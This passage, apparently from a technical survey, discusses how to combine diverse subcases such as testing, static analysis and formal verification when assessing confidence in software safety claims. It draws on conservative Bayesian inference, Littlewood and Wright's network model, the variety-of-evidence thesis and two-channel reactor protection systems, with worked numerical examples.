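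Whether the range matters depends on how much confidence the regulator requires. If the regulator requires 95%, the claim passes in every row, and the engineers don't need to determine how the subcases are related. If the regulator requires 99%, the joint doubt must be no more than 1%, so static analysis has to catch at least 80% of what testing misses. This corresponds to a correlation below about 0.08, or to less than about 0.6 percentage points of doubt in a shared assumption. The engineers can then investigate whether static analysis catches that much, instead of arguing about whether the two techniques are "diverse enough".

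The exercise's weakness is that it gives assessors no way to determine which row applies to their case, and a team under pressure to finish will find reasons to prefer the second. If they cannot defend any of the more favourable rows, they have to use the 95% figure again.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another response, conservative Bayesian inference, also assumes the worst but takes further evidence into account. Bayes' rule normally requires a prior distribution, which states how likely the assessor thought each possible value of an unknown quantity was before seeing the new evidence. Experts can seldom supply one, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the method as considering all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs and reporting the least favourable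 result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea with the Sizewell B reactor in mind in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally supposed to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, but a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that being reasonably confident of the stricter figure allowed them to treat the looser one as true.

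Bishop and colleagues worked out how confident they would have needed to be. Suppose that an assessor's doubt that the probability of failure is below *y* is *x*. The worst prior that fits this belief puts a probability of 1 − *x* on software that fails at exactly the rate *y*, and the remaining *x* on software that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

*x* + *y* − *xy*

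For this to equal one in 1,000 when *y* is one in 10,000, the doubt can be only about 0.09%, so the assessor must be about 99.91% confident of the stricter figure, which is much more than "reasonably confident".

Even one failure-free demand rules out software that fails every time. In workshop slides, Strigini (2023) considers a system that has a 10% chance of being worse than claimed. As safe operation accumulates, one can infer that even if the system is worse than claimed, it cannot be very bad. The worst prior then puts that 10% on software that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have operated without failure so far.

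Bishop and colleagues calculate the effect for an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.05%. Before any operation, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 10%. After 50 demands without a failure it is 0.13%, and after 1,000 it is 0.054%. It never falls below 0.05%, however long the failure-free record, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to any lower value.

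An assessor who thinks that the software might contain no faults can get past this limit. Suppose the assessor assigns 50 of the 90 percentage points to the software being perfect. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case figure is then about 0.019%, roughly a third of the figure without that belief. Bishop and colleagues suggest that simple design and formal verification could support such a belief. A proof and a test record would then both add to confidence without anyone having to multiply the doubts about each. The Fréchet bound does not allow this gain from a second subcase.

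The calculation still relies on assumptions that the two subcases may share, namely that the test demands represent real operation and that the test oracle, which decides whether each result was correct, is never wrong. If the engineers derived both the proof and the oracle from the same faulty specification, the tests could record failures as successes. The assessor's confidence would still grow with every demand, and the worst-case prior would not prevent this, because it accounts for ignorance about the software but not for mistakes in the tests.

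Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. The 2011 calculation assumes that the outcomes of successive demands are independent once the probability of failure is fixed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. They warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, combine statistical evidence with claims that a system improves on an earlier one.

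The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is conservative for predicting the next demand may not be conservative for predicting the next thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

None of these methods applies directly to the running example, because "the program contains no unreachable code" is either true or false and has no failure rate to observe. But the assessors can likewise state one modest belief and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they say only that static analysis catches at least 40% of what testing misses. The joint doubt is then at most 60% of 5%, or 3%, so confidence in the claim is at least 97%. To assume independence, they would have had to defend a figure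 of 90% instead of 40%.

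## Modelling what the subcases share, and when a second one lowers confidence

Assessors who know what two subcases have in common can include it in the calculation instead of assuming independence or the worst case. Littlewood and Wright do this with a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that point to it. When the assessor enters a result, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities throughout the graph, including those of quantities that nobody can observe.

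The claim is that a system's probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000. One subcase is a run of tests, and the other is a mathematical verification of the program against its specification.

### The network

The engineers observe whether the tests recorded a failure and whether the verification succeeded, but nobody can directly observe whether the specification and the test oracle are each correct, or what the system's true probability of failure is.

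The test result depends on the true probability of failure and on the oracle. The verification result depends on the true probability of failure and on the specification. An arrow also runs from the specification to the true probability of failure, because a program built to a wrong specification is more likely to fail in use. Another runs from the specification to the oracle, because people who misunderstood what the system should do when they wrote the specification may misjudge the test results in the same way.

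The arrow from the specification to the oracle links the testing and proof subcases. An assessor who begins to doubt the specification has reason to doubt the oracle too, so the test record becomes weaker evidence even though nobody has found anything wrong with the tests.

Littlewood and Wright assume, pessimistically, that every program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. In their model, a correct oracle detects every failure and raises no false alarms, but verification against a correct specification can still reject a perfect program or pass an imperfect one. They also assume that the test demands represent real operation perfectly, which they admit is unrealistic. They study only the outcome that engineers hope for, in which the tests record no failures and the verification succeeds.

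A simple case shows how much the link between the specification and the oracle matters. Suppose that verification never errs against a correct specification, that there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and that the system passes 4,602 tests. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the two subcases together leave a doubt of 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong in that situation, they leave a doubt of 9.8%, the same as verification alone.

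### How much doubt the two subcases leave

In Littlewood and Wright's main numerical example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. The oracle is wrong half the time if the specification is wrong, compared with one time in eight if the specification is correct. Verification against a correct specification rejects 10% of perfect programs and passes 10% of imperfect ones.

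Verification alone then leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. Multiplying the doubts, as Bloomfield and Rushby would for independent subcases, gives about 0.9%, a seventh of the correct figure.

Much of that gap arises because the assessor in this example starts out about 79% confident in the claim, and multiplying the doubts counts that opinion twice. Updating the odds as if the two results were independent counts it once and gives a doubt of about 4.2%. The rise from 4.2% to 6.2% is due to the link between specification and oracle.

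This table shows the results of Littlewood and Wright's formula as the link gets stronger. The second row is their own example, and the other rows use different values. In every row, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct.

| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
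| 20% (unrelated) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 70% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The doubt after either subcase alone hardly changes, but the doubt after both more than triples. At 70%, successful verification doesn't reduce the doubt that remains after the tests. At 100%, it raises an assessor's doubt from 8.8% after the tests alone to 10.4%. Littlewood and Wright found the same reversal in their graphs, though they wondered whether such a strong correlation was plausible.

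The reversal happens because a successful verification rules out some of the possibilities in which the claim is true and none of those in which it is false, so the false ones end up with a larger share of the total probability. If the specification and the oracle are both right, the clean test run has already ruled out nearly every program that fails too often. Verification can then rule out only programs that satisfy the claim anyway, such as slightly faulty ones that fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and perfect ones that it rejects by mistake. If the specification and the oracle are both wrong, every program passes, so a successful verification rules out nothing.

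Littlewood and Wright also give a more favourable example, in which verification is more reliable. Each subcase alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. This is probably the strongest example in their paper for adding a second subcase. However, they describe the specification and the oracle as positively related, with a covariance of 0.075, while the probabilities they print give a covariance of minus 0.075. With those probabilities, the oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, but only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. If only the sign is reversed, their formula gives a doubt of about 9.1% after both subcases, so most of the benefit in this example comes from a negative relation that few assessors would believe in.

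### When success is suspicious

A long run of good results can reduce confidence even when there is only one subcase. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor expects a program built to a correct specification either to be perfect or to fail about once in 2,500 demands, and either would satisfy the claim. The engineers run 17,921 tests and record no failures, though the assessor would have expected about seven from an imperfect program. A defective oracle would explain this, so the assessor's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Doubt about the specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%, because a defective oracle is more likely when the specification is wrong. Confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8%.

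It is more surprising that two subcases can each raise confidence when used alone and yet be worth less together than one of them. Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for such a case and found this one:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.9627% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The assessor initially puts the chance that the specification is wrong at about one in 2,900. The assessor also thinks that a program built to a correct specification has less than a 1% chance of being perfect, and that verification almost never passes an imperfect one. Verification should therefore succeed only about 0.85% of the time if the specification is correct, whereas it always succeeds if the specification is wrong.

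A successful verification is therefore about 118 times as likely under a wrong specification as under a correct one, and it raises the chance that the specification is wrong to about one in 26. Confidence in the claim still rises, from 80% to 96.6%, because the success also means that the program is almost certainly perfect if the specification is correct, which removes most of the assessor's initial 20% doubt.

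The tests remove that 20% doubt with less loss of confidence in the specification. Programs that fail often would have failed during 10,006 demands, and the clean run raises the chance that the specification is wrong only from 0.034% to 0.042%. Confidence reaches 99.96%.

If the engineers now add the successful verification, it can remove little doubt because almost none of the original doubt is left, but it still makes a wrong specification much more likely, raising the chance to 3.7%. The tests don't protect against this, because in this assessor's view a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle. The doubt in the claim therefore rises from 0.04% to 3.3%, almost ninety times as much.

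The same thing can happen in the running example with less extreme figures. Suppose there is a 2% chance that both teams received an incomplete build of the program, with the debugging modules left out. If they did, there is a 50% chance that the delivered program contains no unreachable code. Suppose also that the static analyser nearly always raises at least one false alarm on a program of this size, so it gives a clean report on only 12% of complete builds without unreachable code. It also gives a clean report on 1% of complete builds with unreachable code, and on every incomplete build.

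| Build the teams received | Unreachable code in the delivered program? | Probability after testing | Chance of a clean report | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 94% | 12% | 84.7% |
| Complete | Yes | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Incomplete | No | 1% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Incomplete | Yes | 1% | 100% | 7.5% |

Testing alone gives the usual 95% confidence. A clean report alone would give the usual 90% for an assessor who started at 80%. Together they give about 92%, which is lower than testing alone.

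The laws of probability imply that if one possible result lowers an assessor's confidence, another must raise it. Here, a clean report lowers confidence because an alarm would have shown the assessors that the analyser had examined the complete build. Their confidence would then have risen slightly, to 95.4%, before anyone investigated the cause of the alarm.

The analysis was still worth doing. The 92% figure uses more information, and the engineers now know to check which build the teams received. If it was the complete one, the same two results give 99.6% confidence.

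### How seriously to take the surprising cases

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs behind the drop from 99.96% to 96.71%, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct, seem unlikely in a real expert. Their pessimistic assumptions may also have contributed to the drop. They say their results don't settle whether such difficulties arise when real experts judge real systems.

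In the last row of the table on the link between specification and oracle, verification raised the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%, under the pessimistic assumption that programs always pass verification against a wrong specification. If their chance of passing were below about 78%, verification would reduce the doubt. But a high chance is plausible, since the developers wrote the program to meet that same specification. The increase also doesn't require extreme beliefs about the specification or the program, only a specification and an oracle that are always right or wrong together.

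Littlewood and Wright found cases in which verification reduced the confidence gained from testing, but none in which testing reduced the confidence gained from verification. They suspect that their model rules out the second kind, but they haven't proved it. In one case, testing that was useful on its own raised the confidence gained from verification only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

If the claim is that the program is perfect, and not merely that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they can prove that testing never hurts. A perfect program cannot fail a test, and the oracle raises no false alarms, so a clean run rules out only imperfect programs:

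P(perfect, given a clean run) = P(perfect) ÷ P(clean run)

The divisor is at most 1, so the result is at least P(perfect). The same argument works when the engineers add the tests to a successful verification. It doesn't work for verification, because verification may reject a perfect program.

Littlewood and Wright did not expect the counter-intuitive results when they built the model. They worked with formulas so that they could trace each result to its cause. They think an assessor who typed numbers into a software package would probably not have noticed the results, or would have struggled to explain them, and they regard them as a strong warning against naively trusting the numerical output of such networks.

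### Why two finished models do not combine

A model of one subcase is easy to get from the joint network. Setting the number of tests to zero leaves the verification model, and letting every program pass verification leaves the testing model. Littlewood and Wright point out that no standard operation builds the joint network from models of single subcases. A model of the tests doesn't include how the oracle and the specification affect the verification result, so someone has to model those links from scratch.

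In their more favourable example, verification alone leaves a doubt of 12% and testing alone leaves 12% or 13%, whichever sign the covariance has. The doubt after both is 4.5% with one sign and 9.1% with the other. A regulator who received only the separate figures for verification and testing, from two different teams, could not tell these situations apart.

This is a problem for any method that starts with the confidence in each subclaim and works up the argument, as Bloomfield and Rushby's does. Their method includes a sideclaim about independence, where engineers can discuss the links between subclaims, but it provides no way to model those links.

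Even this simplified network has twelve adjustable parameters, and it leaves out factors such as staff competence. Few experts could supply twelve credible numbers for a real system. The network is probably most useful for finding the question on which the answer depends. In Littlewood and Wright's example, that question is how likely the oracle is to be wrong if the specification is wrong. Engineers can investigate this by asking who wrote the oracle and the specification, and from what documents.

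### A bound that needs one joint probability

Bloomfield and Littlewood offer a simpler calculation, which extends their ceiling on a single argument to a pair. Let *a* be the doubt that each subcase leaves when its assumptions hold, *p* the chance that a given subcase's assumptions are false, and *r* the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If at least one subcase has sound assumptions, the doubt is at most *a*. If neither has, they again suppose that the claim is false. So

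doubt in the claim ≤ *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*

This is the formula for one subcase with *r* in place of *p*. Bloomfield and Littlewood derive it for subcases whose assumptions are never both true, which is inconsistent with their figures. The formula also holds without that condition, provided that two sound subcases get no more credit than one.

With *a* and *p* both at 10%, one subcase gives 81% confidence. A second raises this to 85.5% if both sets of assumptions fail together 5% of the time, and to 89.1% if they do so 1% of the time, as they would if independent. If they always fail together, *r* is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. Confidence can't exceed 90%, because the bound uses that figure whether one or both subcases are sound. If two sound subcases made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

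A proof and a test run together give more confidence than two test runs, because a proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true. The doubt from testing matters only if the proof's assumptions are false. With the same 10% figures and independent assumptions, the proof and the tests together give 98.1% confidence, compared with 90% from the proof alone and 81% from the tests alone. If both sets of assumptions fail together 5% of the time instead of 1%, the combined confidence drops to 94.5%.

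Bloomfield and Littlewood expect assumptions to fail together more often than they would if they were independent. If engineers discovered that their test demands misrepresented real use, they might also wonder whether they had written the right specification, since either mistake would suggest that they "do not understand things well".

Under this bound, a second subcase can never lower confidence, because *p* and *r* stay the same regardless of the results. Littlewood and Wright's network lets the results change them. In their surprising case, the chance that specification and oracle are both wrong rises from 0.03% to 3.7% once both subcases have succeeded. An assessor who put the original 0.03% into the bound would be far too confident. The bound is still useful, but *r* has to be the assessor's estimate after seeing the results, including any suspicion that they are too good.

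### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Diversity arguments rest on what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, report that some scholars believed they had formally proved it, until Bovens and Hartmann published a model in 2002 and 2003 in which it sometimes fails.

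In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. Less diverse evidence can therefore raise confidence more than diverse evidence does. Suppose that a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, that an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time, and that the hypothesis starts at even odds. Positive reports from two separate sources raise confidence to 83.5%, but two positive reports from one source raise it to 87.9%. An unreliable source would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so getting both is good evidence that the source is reliable.

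Claveau and Grenier find this model of unreliability strange, because two reports from one faulty source share the fault but not the direction of the error. In their own model, an unreliable source has a fixed bias, so it always gives positive reports or always gives negative ones. The assessor learns nothing by asking it the same question again. With the same figures as before, two reports from one source give 69.2%, and two separate sources still give 83.5%. Claveau and Grenier prove that in their model, two fully separate sources always do better than one shared source.

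A fixed bias seems a better model than random error for most safety work, because a wrong specification or a badly configured analyser causes the same mistake each time someone uses it. Random error may be a suitable model for mistakes by human reviewers who lose concentration.

The thesis also fails in Claveau and Grenier's model, but for a different kind of variety. Evidence can be varied because the sources are separate, or because the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, a single source with a 75% chance of being reliable reports on two consequences. Each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. A positive report on one consequence raises confidence to 79%, and a positive report on the other then lowers it to 67%. If the source had repeated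 its first report instead, confidence would have stayed at 79%.

Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences occur together only about 11% of the time, but a source with a positive bias always gives two positive reports. The chance that the source has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after one positive report and to 67% after two.

The same effect occurs in Littlewood and Wright's surprising case, where a perfect program is rare and a wrong specification lets everything pass, just as two true consequences are rare here and a biased source always reports them. In both models, success is more likely if the specification or source is faulty than if it is sound, and the second success is suspect for the same reason as the first.

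Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample works in the opposite direction, because agreement there increases trust in the source. The difference depends on how a faulty source behaves. An unbroken series of successes is unlikely from a source that errs at random but certain from one that approves everything. An engineer therefore needs some idea of how a tool or specification would go wrong before deciding whether two good results from it are reassuring.

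It is harder to say how often the thesis fails. Claveau and Grenier compare two reports on the same consequence with two reports on independent consequences. The reports on the same consequence, though less varied, are stronger evidence in 28% of the possible combinations of the model's parameters if one source gives both reports, and in 18% if the sources are separate. They warn against treating these shares as probabilities, since the combinations are not equally likely in practice. In an earlier version of the model, the thesis seemed to fail only where sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, which would have made the failures easy to dismiss. In the fuller model, it can fail however likely the sources are to be reliable. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

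### Which kind of independence matters

Engineers usually argue that two subcases are diverse by pointing to different techniques, tools and staff. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence, meaning that the lines of evidence rely on different materials, assumptions or theories.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists used several staining and fixing techniques, and both light and electron microscopes, to observe a new structure in bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon attribute the agreement between these methods to a shared step in preparing the samples. However, a conclusion can be true even if its evidence relies on a shared step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty claimed that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. They supported this with six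 kinds of analysis, all performed on material that they had purified in the same way. Critics reasonably objected that the material might contain traces of protein, but the claim was right.

Stegenga and Menon mainly argue that ontic independence isn't enough. They imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla in California. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both of which must be the murderer's. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others in each case. Either clue alone raises the chance that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%.

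The hair and blood tests share no equipment or theory, and neither is faulty. The dependence lies in the suspects themselves, so better laboratories would not help the detective. This effect differs from the one in Littlewood and Wright's network, where success raises doubt about a standard used to judge the system.

Conditional probabilistic independence does guarantee that two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis more strongly than either one alone. Each piece must support the hypothesis by itself, and the two must be independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The factors by which they raise the odds then multiply. Stegenga and Menon concede that this condition is demanding, because investigators seldom know enough about how their evidence arises to tell whether it holds.

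Failing the condition can also strengthen the case, though. Even if the specification and the oracle are certain to be correct, testing and verification are not independent among programs that satisfy Littlewood and Wright's claim. Some of those programs are perfect and tend to pass both. Others fail once in 2,000 demands, so they have only about a 10% chance of passing 4,602 tests, and they seldom pass verification. When the claim is true, a program is therefore more likely to pass both than if the two were independent.

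The case is weaker the more often both subcases would succeed if the claim were false. In Littlewood and Wright's main example, if the claim is true, both subcases succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. If the claim is false, both succeed 15% of the time, compared with 8%. Dependence therefore nearly doubles the chance of joint success when the claim is false, but raises it by only a fifth when the claim is true. An assessor who can estimate only one thing about a pair of subcases should probably estimate how often both would succeed if the claim were false.

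## Showing why particular subcases fail differently

How often two subcases would both succeed on a false claim depends on the mistakes each technique tends to make. Engineers usually know something about these mistakes, and can use that knowledge to justify the gain in confidence from a particular pair of subcases without assuming that subcases are independent in general. Bloomfield and Rushby advocate this approach, which they describe as a separately justified theory for a specific combination of evidence. They prefer it to a Bayesian network for most purposes, but develop it only in a brief example.

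Their example combines static analysis with a demanding kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is running. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. These tests would reveal that a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", and researchers have established that they also detect certain other classes of fault. Static analysis can detect different classes, such as reading a variable before setting it. A theory of the combination would identify which classes each technique finds and show that few important ones escape both.

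In the running example, such a theory might start from two kinds of leftover routine, each accounting for half of the concerns. Nothing calls the first kind, but the program appears able to reach the second through a jump whose target it computes at run time. The table gives invented figures for two possibilities. In both, testing misses 5% of the concerns overall and static analysis misses 10%.

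| Weak points of the two techniques | Kind of routine | Testing misses | Static analysis misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Nothing calls it | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Different | Behind a computed jump | 1% | 19% | 0.19% |
| The same | Nothing calls it | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| The same | Behind a computed jump | 9% | 19% | 1.71% |

The doubt left after both subcases is 0.14% if their weak points differ and 0.86% if they are the same, compared with the 0.5% that independence would give. The calculation still multiplies within each kind of routine, so it is only valid if the techniques are independent there. That is easier to defend than independence across all routines, because the engineers have already separated out one obvious reason for the techniques to fail together. They could check the percentages by planting routines of both kinds in a copy of the program and counting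 how many each technique finds.

The same arithmetic applies to machines. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the probability that two fallible channels both fail on a demand as the product of their separate failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the table, the covariance is minus 0.36 percentage points in the first case and plus 0.36 in the second. The covariance is very hard to estimate for a real system, so Littlewood and Rushby look for a way to combine channels that doesn't require it.

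### A channel that may be perfect

Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was entirely correct. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly have claimed that its design contained no faults. A regulator would hardly accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as probable.

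Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different measure for each channel. Channel A is complex and will fail now and then, so they use its probability of failure on demand, *p*A. Channel B is simple, and they use its probability of being imperfect, *p*B. A perfect channel would never suffer a critical failure, however long it operated, but it may still depart from its detailed requirements in ways that don't matter for safety.

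On any demand, the system survives if A works, and it also survives if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still handle the demand, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, namely that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × *p*B

Suppose that A is known to fail on one demand in 1,000. Learning that B has a fault somewhere tells the assessor nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the conditional probability is still one in 1,000. The bound becomes

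P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The step doesn't work for two ordinary channels, because if B fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, and A is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so it is the same on easy and hard demands. The theory therefore gets independence by replacing "B fails on this demand" with "B is imperfect", a broader event that can make the result considerably more pessimistic. If an imperfect B failed on only a tenth of the demands on which A fails, the true figure would be one in a million.

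Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof of correctness as evidence that lowers *p*B, along with testing and review. Engineers can produce such a proof, but Littlewood and Rushby reject replacing "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof of correctness", because a channel proved correct against a wrong specification can still fail. They consider values of *p*B between 1% and 0.01% credible for a simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, though they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

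### When the two probabilities are uncertain

So far the argument has taken *p*A and *p*B as known. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, for example, still cannot predict the next toss, and no amount of study will change that. If they don't know whether the coin is fair, they have a further uncertainty, which more tosses would reduce. "A fails" and "B is imperfect" are independent only with respect to the first kind. Assessors also have the second kind, because they don't know *p*A or *p*B, and their opinions about the two are probably linked. If A fails during testing, they may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements and begin to doubt B as well.

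The effect can be large. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements. If they did, A fails on 5% of demands and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, A fails on about one demand in 2,000 and B has about a 0.5% chance of being imperfect. On average, A still fails on one demand in 1,000 and B still has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so multiplying the averages gives one in 100,000 as before. But averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 25 in 100,000, almost all of it from the 1% chance of a misunderstanding.

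Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability *C* for mistakes common to both channels. They assume that such a mistake makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. If *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average values when there is no such mistake, and *C* has absorbed all the links between them,

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

They argue that *C* can account for all the links because difficult demands no longer matter. A mechanically checked proof covers every demand alike, so the assessor has no reason to trust B less because A is more likely to fail on certain demands. The links that remain must come from something common to both channels, such as a shared mechanism or the reading of the requirements.

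In the worked example, *C* is one in 100,000, *P*A is one in 1,000 and *P*B is one in 100. The bound is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from *C*. If the engineers improved both channels to one in 10,000, the product of *P*A and *P*B would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would remain just above one in 100,000.

The weak point is the value of *C*. Littlewood and Rushby think a well-designed system might justify one in ten million for genuine common causes, but they choose the larger figure so that it also covers linked opinions about the channels. That figure is a convention, borrowed from a limit that British assessors place on such claims. In the example of the misunderstood requirements, the chance of a shared mistake was a thousand times greater. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that readers could take their result as a reason to doubt any claim of extreme reliability.

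Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* takes another route to the same problem. As Littlewood and Rushby summarise it, assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below one in 100 million. This holds regardless of how their opinions about the two channels depend on each other. The doubts add up because the conclusion relies on both statements being true. The second channel here allows a much stronger claim, but with less confidence. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

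### From channels to subcases

Littlewood and Rushby's theory concerns equipment, but engineers could design a subcase on the same principle. A static analyser that treats a routine as reachable unless it can show otherwise will miss some unreachable code, and this will tend to be in the difficult routines where testers also struggle. If the analyser instead flags every block of code that it cannot show to be reachable, it will miss no unreachable code as long as it works as designed. The 10% doubt then concerns the analyser as a whole, for instance whether it has a defect or the wrong settings, and a difficult routine is no longer a reason for both subcases to fail.

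The drawback is more false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby find a similar problem with their two channels, since either one can shut down a healthy reactor, and they include unnecessary shutdowns in their overall measure of risk.

A reactor protection system faces many demands, so "A fails on this demand" is a chance event with a long-run frequency. The claim in the running example has no such frequency, and all the doubt about it comes from a lack of information. The assessors are therefore always in the position of someone who doesn't know *p*A or *p*B. A good theory of the combination can remove difficult code as a source of dependence, but the assessors still have to look for mistakes that would mislead both the testers and the analysts.

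### What makes two subcases different

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish two kinds of independence between items of evidence. Items are conceptually independent if they rest on different theories, as static analysis and testing do, because only testing runs the program. Items are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, as when engineers test a program on an office computer and then on the hardware that will control the plant. Weaver and colleagues rank having both kinds first, conceptual independence alone second and mechanistic independence alone third.

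The ranking makes sense as a general rule. A second round of tests on different hardware can reveal a fault in the first test rig, but if the testers never thought of some operating condition, both rounds will omit it. A static analyser doesn't depend on the testers having thought of that condition. But conceptually independent evidence can still share a flaw. Weaver and colleagues give an example that closely fits the unreachable code, in which two items of evidence rely on the same incorrect control flow graph, a map of the routes that execution can take through a program. A coverage tool may use the graph to list what the tests should exercise, and a static analyser may use it to decide what the program can reach. If the graph omits a debugging routine, the coverage tool won't report the routine as untested and the analyser won't report it as unreachable.

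In Stegenga and Menon's detective example, the hair and blood tests shared no theory or equipment but still misled in combination. Schupbach goes further in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, arguing that definitions based on probabilistic independence miss the kind of diversity that matters when scientists check a result in several ways. He proposes an eliminative account instead, in which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out rival explanations. Engineers can use this idea to choose subcases. If the tests found nothing, one rival explanation is that the testers overlooked a rare operating mode. Static analysis is a useful second subcase because it can rule this out, which repeating the tests on other hardware can't do.

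Choosing a second subcase this way requires knowing how the first might fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood compare it with designing a protection system, where designers use their knowledge of the plant to decide whether to monitor temperature and pressure or temperature and flow rate. They contrast this "forced" diversity with "natural" diversity, where teams just work separately. Forced diversity may even do better than independence, as in the first half of the table above. But Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that a subcase designed to avoid one weakness may introduce new ones.

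Subcases can use separate people, tools, data or specifications, and each kind of separation protects against a different kind of mistake. Two analysts are unlikely to make the same slip, but both will be wrong if they work from the same wrong document. Using tools from two suppliers protects against a defect in either, unless the defect is in a component that both tools use to read the program. A second set of test data helps if the first set was unrepresentative, though not if both came from the same faulty recorder. Separate specifications are probably the most valuable and the most neglected, since two teams seldom each study the plant to work out what the software should do.

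Separate pieces of equipment can fail together if their designs share a mistaken idea. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 incident in which an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer used its warnings only if both control computers had failed. The same mistaken notion of a healthy computer therefore disabled both the control and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case of the whole system, because faults often lie in the requirements for individual components.

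### Tracing two subcases back to what they share

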